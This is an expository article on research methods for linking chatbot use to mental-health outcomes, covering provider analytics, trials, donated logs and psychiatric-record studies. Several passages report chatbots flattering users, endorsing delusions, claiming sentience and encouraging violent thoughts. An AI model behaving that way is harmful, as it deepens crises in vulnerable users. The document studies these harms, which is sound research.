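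Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users come to serious harm, and the exclusions remove half of them but only a tenth of everyone else. The sample will contain 50 harmed users among about 90,000, so the harm rate will appear to be 0.056% instead of 0.1%. The analyst can't correct this without knowing how many excluded users came to harm. If users of one model version were more likely to delete their chats after a crisis, that version would look safer than it was.

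### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign.

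| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

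When a condition is this rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of the flagged cases wrong. Suppose that 500 in a million users are planning suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The company would report a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%, and about seven in ten flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it does not report either error rate in its post. Readers could correct the estimate if they had both rates, but a small error in the false positive rate would change the result considerably.

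The classifiers also miss people who don't write about their symptoms, and they might flag people who aren't ill, such as a novelist writing about a character's breakdown.

OpenAI cautions that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. If the estimate for psychosis fell from 0.07% to 0.05%, fewer people might be ill, the classifier might be stricter, or ChatGPT might have gained many healthy users.

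The same post reports that after an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in these kinds of conversations. That is probably good news, but the clinicians who helped evaluate the replies agreed on which were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and the post has no data on whether users' health improved.

### Wellbeing and change over time

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study chats that could distort a user's view of reality. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to do so, while about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and it mostly rose with the user's vulnerability. But privacy restrictions limited the team to single transcripts, so Nadia's chats in March, May and August would have looked like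 those of three different people.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies that Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only totals and cluster descriptions. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude, and its early results show that warmth from Claude tends to coincide with positive feelings in the user. This could be because warm replies cheer people up or because cheerful people get warmer replies. The study also relied on Claude to infer users' feelings from the transcripts instead of asking the users.

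Anthropic withheld the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic, where nobody could check the answers against the text.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 individual new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and analysed all their conversations, about 813,000 in total. Microsoft removed personal details from the text and replaced identities with anonymous IDs, and the researchers published only averages over more than 200 users.

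Copilot users' requests became longer and more complex overall, but individual users' requests changed only about a third as much. Most of the overall trend came from new users who used Copilot differently from the start. A company that sees only monthly totals can't distinguish users whose health is getting worse from new users who were already unwell.

The Copilot study did not measure anything about health, and its label for whether Copilot had completed a user's task was unreliable. Two people judging this agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked, and the model's labels matched theirs even less often. Still, the study shows that a provider can follow thousands of people for months without anyone outside the company seeing an individual record.

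### Why nobody can add the outcome later

A hospital can't find out whether flattery by Claude is linked to admissions by combining Anthropic's published totals with its own admissions data. Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation with Claude. Claude flatters 100 of them, and the hospital admits 10 of the 1,000 over the next six months. Anthropic reports that 10% of conversations contained flattery, and the hospital reports that 1% of people were admitted. Both figures would be the same whether all 10 people admitted were among those Claude flattered or none were.

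| | Admitted, of the 100 flattered | Admitted, of the 900 not flattered |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery looks dangerous | 10 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Flattery looks harmless or even protective | 0 (0%) | 10 (1.1%) |

Both reports could be perfectly accurate in either situation, and a bigger sample would not help researchers tell the two apart. They would need to know whether the people Claude flattered are the same people the hospital admitted.

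The problem is worse in practice because Clio counts conversations rather than people, so a user with 200 chats could appear in dozens of clusters. Each of the 2026 studies also drew its own random sample, so a person in one would probably not be in the next. Researchers couldn't compare places instead, because Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, does not support analysis by geography.

One of Anthropic's criteria for releasing data is "no linkage", meaning that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. A study linking conversations to users' later health depends on that match, so it cannot use data that meets this criterion. Better technology won't change this as long as the aim is to publish anonymous totals.

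Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company runs a separate version of Clio for safety work, and that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. This version also omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit. Anthropic uses it to find people who break its rules, and could presumably use it to find the records of people who had asked to be in a study.

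### The same attributes for people who agree

For consenting users, a provider would need only the first stage of Clio. A model would answer a fixed set of questions about each of Nadia's conversations, such as whether she seemed distressed and whether Claude endorsed a claim that people were plotting against her. It could also answer "not applicable". The provider would then release one row per conversation, with a study number, the date, the model version and the answers, but no text. OpenAI and MIT have already applied classifiers to volunteers' chats in their wellbeing studies.

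Nadia's rows might show that Claude agreed with her about the plot in 2 of her 30 conversations in April and 19 of 41 in May. Researchers could put her September admission next to those numbers and look for participants who had similar worries in April but whose chatbot had disagreed. They could also add outcomes that happened after the model read the chats, because the study number would still refer to the same person a year later.

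Consent would also make the labels easier to check. Some participants would probably let clinicians read a sample of their conversations, so researchers could estimate how often the labels are wrong for the questions about emotion and chatbot behaviour that Anthropic has not validated. If researchers later thought of a better question, the provider could run it on the stored logs.

The computing would cost very little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting attributes. At that rate, extracting attributes from 400 conversations for each of 5,000 participants would cost about $900. The estimate assumes conversations of around 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so much longer ones would cost several times more.

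Removing the text would not make the rows anonymous. A relative could recognise someone from a record showing that she chatted at 3 a.m. on eleven particular nights and then stopped for two weeks. The rows would need much stronger protection than Clio's published totals, although the final results could still be averages over large groups, as in the Copilot study.

Classification errors would also remain a problem. Averaging over a few hundred conversations partly cancels out random errors but not consistent ones. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT is more validating when people talk about personal distress. If a classifier labeled that validation as sycophancy, depressed users would appear to have more sycophantic chatbots, and the error would create a false link between sycophancy and depression in the study's results.

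## Cohorts of users who consent to be followed

A cohort is a group of people whom researchers follow over time. Chatbot users can join one in two ways. The provider can ask them about their health and attach the answers to the logs it already stores, or users can give researchers copies of their logs and answer the researchers' health questions. Researchers have tried both, but most of their published experiments lasted four weeks or less, which is too short to follow an illness like Nadia's that took six months to develop.

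### OpenAI's survey of voice users

In November 2024, some people who opened ChatGPT in a browser saw a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions about how they used and perceived the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4,076 people answered. Of these, 2,333 came from a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT aloud. The other 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

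OpenAI stored each survey answer under the user's internal account identifier. It also ran 25 classifiers over transcripts of the users' voice conversations to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. It kept the labels and discarded the text. The labels and survey answers shared an identifier, so they were easy to join.

The joined data covered only about 400 survey respondents, all of whom held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations, which is modest evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the survey covered ChatGPT, not mood, sleep or illness, so it could not show whether anyone's health had changed.

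OpenAI also followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. For each user and classifier, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that the classifier flagged. Most of the lines were flat or sloped down, and a small group sloped up. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they knew too little about these users to tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives was responsible for the trends. Nadia's line would have risen in May whether the cause was her chatbot's agreement or a worsening quarrel with her manager. A few monthly questions about sleep and mood would have helped separate the two causes.

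The team also started following people only after they had become heavy users, so it missed whatever had happened on the way there.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes this study as an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, but the paper reports about 36 million classifier results from just over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's staff did the platform analysis. Outsiders can't repeat it, but they can reuse the classifiers because OpenAI published the prompts.

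### The 28-day trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The team recruited 2,539 people online, gave them new ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study each earned $100.

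The team randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality. It also randomly assigned each person a kind of conversation. Some people received a personal topic every day, such as their most treasured memory. Others received practical topics, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. About 109 people finished in each of the nine groups.

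| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The trial measured all four outcomes with questionnaires. It took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so it would miss any harm that appeared in the first few days and then stayed the same.

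In March 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that people in the voice groups ended the trial less lonely and less dependent than people in the text groups, after adjustment for how long each person had used ChatGPT. Adjusting for usage can undo part of the randomisation, because the assigned condition may itself have affected how long people talked. The heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic. The result to rely on is in the revised paper, where Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

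The revised paper does find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in social contact, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Time spent wasn't randomly assigned, because participants decided how much to talk beyond the daily five minutes. Someone whose friend moved away in week two might well have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people.

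On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also had less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Ibrahim and colleagues did include such a group in their three-week trial.

Heavy users also create a measurement problem. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation in the trial as containing, say, a request for support if the classifier flagged any message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of conversations with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotionally involved even if they weren't. To check this, the team worked out how likely a random sample of K messages from a conversation would be to include at least one flagged message.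 If the classifier flags m of N messages, and N is at least K, the adjusted score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A conversation with one flag among 100 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1 when K is 10. With this adjustment the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern remained.

OpenAI provided the accounts. Four of the eleven authors were from OpenAI and the other seven were from MIT. The two organisations obtained ethics approval together and registered their research questions in advance, which makes it harder to quietly omit an unwelcome result. Participants explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data. For the platform study, Phang and colleagues instead refer to OpenAI's data usage policy.

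The trial had nearly all five parts of a linked study, but it lacked a clinical outcome and enough time for one to occur. It also did not capture anything that participants typed into their ordinary accounts.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect on social health or relationships. Their study followed 183 people for 21 days, so it could easily have missed a small or slow effect.

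### Four weeks with Ash

The company Slingshot AI built Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Users can agree during sign-up to let researchers use their de-identified data, and the app offers them a short health questionnaire every two weeks. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026 and completed the questionnaire at the start and after four weeks.

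The users reported small improvements, ranging from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. Their average rating of their own sleep rose from 4.38 to 5.02 out of 10, and their life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46. They also left home slightly more often. A single question measured each outcome.

Ash may have helped these people, but the study can't show that it did, because it has no comparison group. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. A waiting-list group, like the one in the trial by Heinz and colleagues, would show how much people improve without the app. The analysis also leaves out everyone who didn't answer the second questionnaire, including anyone who got worse and deleted the app. The people who remained were heavy users, with a median of 39 hours of session time in four weeks, although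 the app was probably open but idle for some of that time.

People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, but days of use explained only about 1% of the differences in their final scores. Feeling better may also make it easier to keep using Ash.

More unusually, Van Swearingen and colleagues looked for one possible harm of a flattering chatbot, that it might encourage grandiose beliefs. They asked users how far they agreed that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average score was 2.19 out of 4 at the start and 2.18 at the end. This suggests that the typical user did not become more grandiose, but a few users still could have. If 13 of the 1,284 users had moved up two points, the average would have risen by only 0.02, which is within the study's margin of error. Publishing the number of users whose score rose sharply, along with what Ash had said to them, would help.

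Slingshot AI runs the app that collected the logs and the answers, and three of the four authors list the company as an affiliation. The fourth is Sarma, the UCSF psychiatrist who described the possible relations between chatbot use and psychosis. The company could run a better study. It already repeats its questionnaire every two weeks, so it could ask new users for permission to keep sending it for a year and to contact them if they stop using Ash.

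### How users give their logs to researchers

In data donation, users give researchers exports of their own chatbot logs. The researchers can then study the chatbot without the company's cooperation or approval of the results.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this method with Character.AI. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants had to have used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. The survey paid $4, and 1,131 people completed it. They could donate their chats for another $20, and 237 did.

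To donate, participants installed a Chrome extension that saved their Character.AI conversations to a file on their own computer. They could read the file and delete anything they didn't want to share. Nothing left the computer until they uploaded the file at the end of the survey. The researchers stored the files on university servers and collected no names or other identifying details. They used a language model on their own server to summarise each chat session, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the summaries by purpose. They also used a model to paraphrase every conversation they quoted, so that nobody could recognise a participant by their exact words.

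Donors shared 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages. These showed that people's descriptions of their own chatbot use can be misleading. Of the people surveyed, 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so the survey answers and the classifications could both be correct under different definitions of companionship.

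Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions on topics including loneliness, life satisfaction and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point scale than others with similar characteristics. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensely or told them more about themselves. Among Character.AI users overall, however, those who used it more intensely tended to have higher well-being in the survey data. A study that measured only hours of use could miss this difference between companionship use and use in general.

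The logs went back as far as November 2022, but the survey took place only once, so the study can't show whether the low well-being or the companionship came first. The ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

### Correcting for who donates

Only 21% of the people surveyed donated their chats. Zhang and colleagues compared donors with non-donors and found that donors had lower well-being and were more willing to tell a chatbot about themselves. The paper is inconsistent about how intensely donors used Character.AI. The text describes them as more intense users, but the regression table gives intensity a coefficient of −0.57, and in the caption, more intense users are also described as less likely to donate. That coefficient means each extra point on the intensity scale is associated with about 43% lower odds of donating, among people who are alike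 on the other measures. The sentence in the text is probably a mistake, since it cites this same table.

The team tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which consists of two equations. Let W be a person's well-being and x the things that might explain it, such as age and the share of their chats that are about companionship:

W = βx + u.

Here β is the relationship the researchers want to estimate, and u is everything else that affects well-being. Now let z be the things that predict donation. A person donates if

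γz + v > 0,

where v is everything unmeasured that makes the person more or less willing to donate.

If u and v are unrelated, there's no need for a correction. But suppose that some people have nobody to confide in, which makes them unhappier and also keener to show their chats to a researcher. Then donors will be unhappier than x predicts. If u and v follow bell curves and v has a standard deviation of 1, the average well-being of donors is

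E(W | donates) = βx + ρσλ.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between u and v, and σ is the standard deviation of u. λ is the height of the standard bell curve at γz divided by the area under the curve to the left of γz. That area is the person's predicted chance of donating. λ is large for people who donated despite a low predicted chance, because unmeasured factors must have strongly favored donating. The last column below assumes that ρσ is −0.5.

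| Predicted chance of donating | λ | Shift in a donor's expected well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 80% | 0.35 | −0.17 |

Researchers estimate the donation equation using data from everyone in the survey, calculate λ for each donor and add it to the well-being equation as another variable. If the assumptions hold, this removes the bias from the estimate of β.

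The method works best when some variable affects whether people donate but not their well-being. Zhang and colleagues didn't have one. Every variable in their donation equation (gender, age, relationship status and how long the person had used Character.AI) is also in their well-being equation. The model can then distinguish selection from, say, an ordinary effect of age only by the slight curve in λ, whose shape depends on the assumption about bell curves. The donation equation also omits intensity of use and willingness to disclose, although both clearly predicted who donated.

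The results from the donated chats are correspondingly imprecise. On a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated baseline for well-being lay between 4.31 and 4.83 in the survey data and between 0.61 and 6.71 in the corrected analysis of the chats. The second range is wider partly because there were far fewer donors. The corrected analysis still found lower well-being among people with more companionship chats, but I would not rely on the correction to make that finding representative of all Character.AI users.

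A future study could improve on this cheaply by randomising the payment. If half the participants were offered $10 for their chats and the rest $40, the amount would affect who donated but would be unrelated to how happy participants already were.

Modeling who donates cannot recover messages that donors removed. If Nadia deleted her chats about the plot before uploading the rest, she would count as a donor with an unremarkable log. The extension could at least record how many messages each person removed and from which dates.

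### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With the individuals' consent, the organisation removed identifying details before passing the logs on, so the researchers didn't learn the participants' ages or anything else about their backgrounds.

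The final 19 logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model from Google then labelled the whole collection. On 560 messages that people also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613, but many individual labels must still be wrong.

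Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Of the chatbot messages, 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient and more than 80% had signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. This may be because affectionate messages keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed become affectionate.

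These logs are the best public evidence of what happens inside such conversations, and journalists' reporting corroborated some of the events. But Moore and colleagues recruited only people who reported harm and then left out logs with no sign of delusions, so everyone in the study had used a chatbot and had a bad outcome. The 80% figure doesn't help explain who becomes delusional if chatbots are just as sycophantic with people who stay well, though it might explain a lot if the figure for people who stay well is 30%.

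The team says its study was meant to be descriptive, and it has published its labelling tool, so others can measure how common each behaviour is among people who weren't recruited because of harm. Sehgal and colleagues could do this by applying the same 28 definitions to their volunteers' ChatGPT histories, which they already hold along with the volunteers' depression scores. The comparison would be imperfect, since the volunteers probably had shorter conversations and used different model versions, but it wouldn't require any new participants.

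### Simulating the crisis instead

Researchers can also use donated logs to build simulated users. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people on Prolific for at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They screened 203 of the 281 eligible people for valid donations and used the histories of 22. They downloaded the logs and removed identifying details with what the paper calls "secure custom infrastructure".

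A model condensed each history into a series of developments in the person's life. The team combined these with different tones and levels of health knowledge to make 1,584 simulated users, or 72 for each real one. Every simulated user had 60 sessions with a chatbot that could remember earlier sessions. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. After a crisis, the chatbot often recommended next steps before the user was ready for them. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it frequently left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up later.

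Simulating users shows how a chatbot behaves over many sessions without putting a real person through a crisis, and a single-reply test would have missed the lack of follow-up. However, simulated users have no health to measure, so a clinician can judge that advice came too early but can't observe whether it made anyone better or worse. The 14,256 simulations are also based on the lives of only 22 people, and running more of them wouldn't make that group more varied.

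### What a proper follow-up cohort would add

A better cohort would enrol people before anything had gone wrong. If Nadia had joined in March, researchers would have known how she slept and what she believed about her colleagues before the chatbot began agreeing with her. The cohort would also include many people with similar troubles who never became ill, providing the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. It would have to be large, though, because most participants will stay well.

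The study would also measure health repeatedly. Suppose Nadia answered short questionnaires about sleep, mood and unusual beliefs every two weeks. If her sleep collapsed in early April and the chatbot began agreeing with her more in May, the increased agreement couldn't have caused the first bad nights, though it might have made things worse later. Several scores from before any change would also help researchers recognise people who had joined during a bad fortnight and then returned to normal.

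Participants could agree at the start to later searches of their health records. The consent form should ask for this permission separately from permission to use the chats, and should name the kinds of records and how long the permission lasts. Ash's users gave permission to use de-identified app data, but that would not obviously cover a search of hospital files. Zhang and colleagues could not look up their 237 donors' health records because they deliberately never learned who the donors were. To link records while protecting privacy, researchers need to keep participants' names and dates of birth in a separate file, managed by people who never see the conversations.

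Some of the necessary software exists. Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026) describe Cloze, an open-source platform on which researchers can run their own chat service for participants, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or their own servers. It records consent along with the time, model version and instructions behind every message, and it can randomly assign people to different chatbots. A hospital can run it entirely on its own computers. This gives researchers a far better record than an export does. But people may behave differently when they know researchers are monitoring the service, and Nadia might have shared her worries about the plot only with the chatbot on her phone. A cohort could use Cloze for experiments and donated logs to study everyday use.

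### When a participant is in danger

Researchers who collect these logs will find people at risk. In the Character.AI study, 18.0% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most about themselves involved suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues confirmed that users expressed such thoughts in 69 messages, and one of their 19 participants had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

If a participant uploads her log on the first of each month and writes on the third that she wants to die, researchers won't receive the message for about four weeks. Researchers should explain this delay when participants enrol, so that nobody assumes someone is monitoring their messages. A provider that labels conversations as they happen could raise an alarm within minutes, but most of its alarms might be false when the danger is rare. Someone with clinical training would have to check them and decide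 whom to call.

The team needs to settle the details before it collects the first log, including who is on duty at weekends and when to contact a participant's doctor. It also needs a phone number for every participant, which rules out a fully anonymous study. Cloze provides part of such a plan, with keyword alerts, personal safety plans for participants and crisis instructions that individual researchers can't remove. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions work only if the model follows them, and they don't claim to guarantee safety.

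Helping people also changes the results. If a nurse calls Nadia in August and she gets treatment in time, she may never be admitted to the ward, and her chatbot will look safer than it was. The nurse should still call, but researchers can record every intervention and count urgent referrals as an outcome alongside admissions. They should also use the same rules for everyone. If they check the logs of people with sycophantic chatbots more closely, they will find more problems in that group simply because they looked harder.

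### People who drop out and people who never agreed

In the OpenAI–MIT trial, 61% of the people recruited did not finish, even though it lasted only four weeks and offered $100. A cohort that runs for a year or two will lose many more unless researchers work hard to keep participants. Shorter questionnaires, payment for each questionnaire and a phone call after a missed one would all help.

Health records are probably the best protection against dropout, because researchers with Nadia's permission could find her admission even after she stopped answering questionnaires. The consent form should therefore let people stop answering questions without cancelling access to their records. Some will still want to withdraw completely. By August, Nadia might believe that the researchers are in league with her colleagues, and they would have to respect her decision to leave. If the consent form allows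 it, the researchers should at least report how many people withdrew and their last scores.

Nadia's colleagues never agreed to take part. Her log contains their names, her suspicions about them and perhaps something one of them told her about a divorce or an illness. Asking them for permission would be impractical and would reveal that Nadia had been writing about them to a chatbot.

Software on her own computer could replace each name with a consistent label before she uploads the log, so that "Colleague A" always refers to the same person. Researchers could still see that her suspicions had spread from one colleague to three. Labels won't hide every clue to who these people are, so researchers should also promise not to try to identify them.

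That promise needs an exception for threats. One participant in the Stanford study came to believe they had to kill OpenAI employees. If a cohort member writes something similar about a colleague, the research team may need to find out who "Colleague A" is and warn them. The software should therefore leave the key that links labels to names with the participant or a separate custodian, and the consent form should say when the team will ask for it.

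## What clinical records show about chatbot use

Hospital records show who fell ill and when, which a cohort study can miss if a volunteer falls ill and drops out without explanation. But the records mention chatbot use only if the patient brought it up and a clinician noted it. Research teams in Denmark and Tennessee have searched psychiatric records for such notes, and a few doctors have read their patients' chats.

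### How to search clinical notes

Hospital records have coded fields for diagnoses and drugs but generally not for chatbot use. If Nadia's file mentions her chatbot, it will be in a written note, such as "awake until 3 a.m. on chat gtp, says it understands the situation at work". Researchers therefore choose a group of patients and a period, then search by computer for every note that contains certain words.

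The search terms researchers choose largely determine which records they find. A search for "ChatGPT" brings up few irrelevant notes but misses the patient whose doctor wrote "AI girlfriend". A search for "AI" would find that patient, but also some heart patients, because cardiologists abbreviate aortic insufficiency as "AI". Neither search would find a note that misspells ChatGPT as "chat gtp", which researchers would have to include as a separate term.

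People then have to read the retrieved notes, discard the irrelevant ones and sort the rest into categories. Usually two readers do this independently and compare their answers. The share of notes on which they agree is easy to understand but flattering, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share on which they agreed and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

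High agreement means that two people understood a note in the same way. The clinician who wrote it may still have misunderstood the patient.

### Thirty-eight patients in Central Denmark

In the Danish study described in *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University searched the records of the public psychiatric service for a region of about 1.4 million people. Between September 2022 and June 2025, the service treated nearly 54,000 patients, and its staff wrote more than ten million notes.

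The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and "chatboot". They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people most often misspell its name. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common consequence was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts that seemed to get worse, or had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves. Five with eating disorders used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few became more manic, or turned to a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

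The notes also described 52 patients whose chatbot use looked helpful, compared with 38 whose use was potentially harmful, although nobody measured whether any of the 52 got better. Thirty-two of them had used a chatbot to learn about their symptoms, to talk through problems as they might with a therapist, or for company when they were lonely. The other 20 had used one to organise practical tasks.

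*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, the team's preprint, concludes that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. This is sensible clinical caution, but the records can't show whether cutting down helps. That would require comparing patients who cut down with similar patients who didn't.

### Seventy-three patients at Vanderbilt

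The second study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there searched their records because they had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The team released a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, in June 2026 and published the final version in October. The main counts are the same in both.

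For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used broader search terms than the Danish researchers, including "AI", but kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The notes covered December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 73 remained after the computer search and the reading of notes. The team sorted these patients into three groups.

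| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | Neutral chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| Men | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalisation | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

The third group is a useful precaution. Someone who believes that an AI has put a chip in his head may never have used ChatGPT, but a careless search would count him as harmed by it.

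The readers agreed 86.1% of the time. If they used the three categories about as often as the final counts suggest, they would agree about 35% of the time by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.8. They also sorted the 28 cases of AI psychosis by the chatbot's apparent role, using a scheme published by Flathers, Roux and Torous. They agreed on 83.3% of these, which gives a kappa of about 0.7 by the same method. The chatbot was an "amplifier" that made existing symptoms worse in 18 cases, and the object of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

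The 61% in a first episode is the most interesting result. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so a chatbot that always has an answer may be especially risky for them. This fits Nadia, who spent the spring looking for an explanation of her colleagues' behaviour.

But the way doctors take histories could produce the same pattern. Doctors treating a first psychotic episode want to know what changed in the patient's life, so they will probably hear about the chatbot. They may ask less about a relapse in someone with long-standing schizophrenia once they learn that the patient stopped taking medication. With only 28 patients, the true share in a first episode could also plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

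Patients in a first episode of psychosis may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five were in both groups. These patients had presumably been admitted earlier for something other than psychosis. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication. These figures make it less likely that chatbots are causing psychosis in many previously healthy people, at least among the patients Vanderbilt sees.

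Bergson and colleagues also note that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That period makes up about 57% of the months searched, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. The excess could come from GPT-4o, growth in chatbot use, or doctors paying more attention. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the cases, and GPT-5 was already out during the last eight months of the search. The team acknowledges that its design can't establish causation.

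### What the counts leave out

Neither study measures the rate of harm among chatbot users. The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of the people who received mental health care there, most of whom may never have used a chatbot. The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07% of the patients in that study, most of whom may also never have used one. Dividing the 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot gives 30%, which is even more misleading because psychiatrists have little reason to record harmless uses, such as planning a holiday.

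Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but these figures measure different things. Theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a single week and of messages. OpenAI also counted anyone who seemed psychotic, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse. The similarity between 0.013% and 0.01% is most likely a coincidence.

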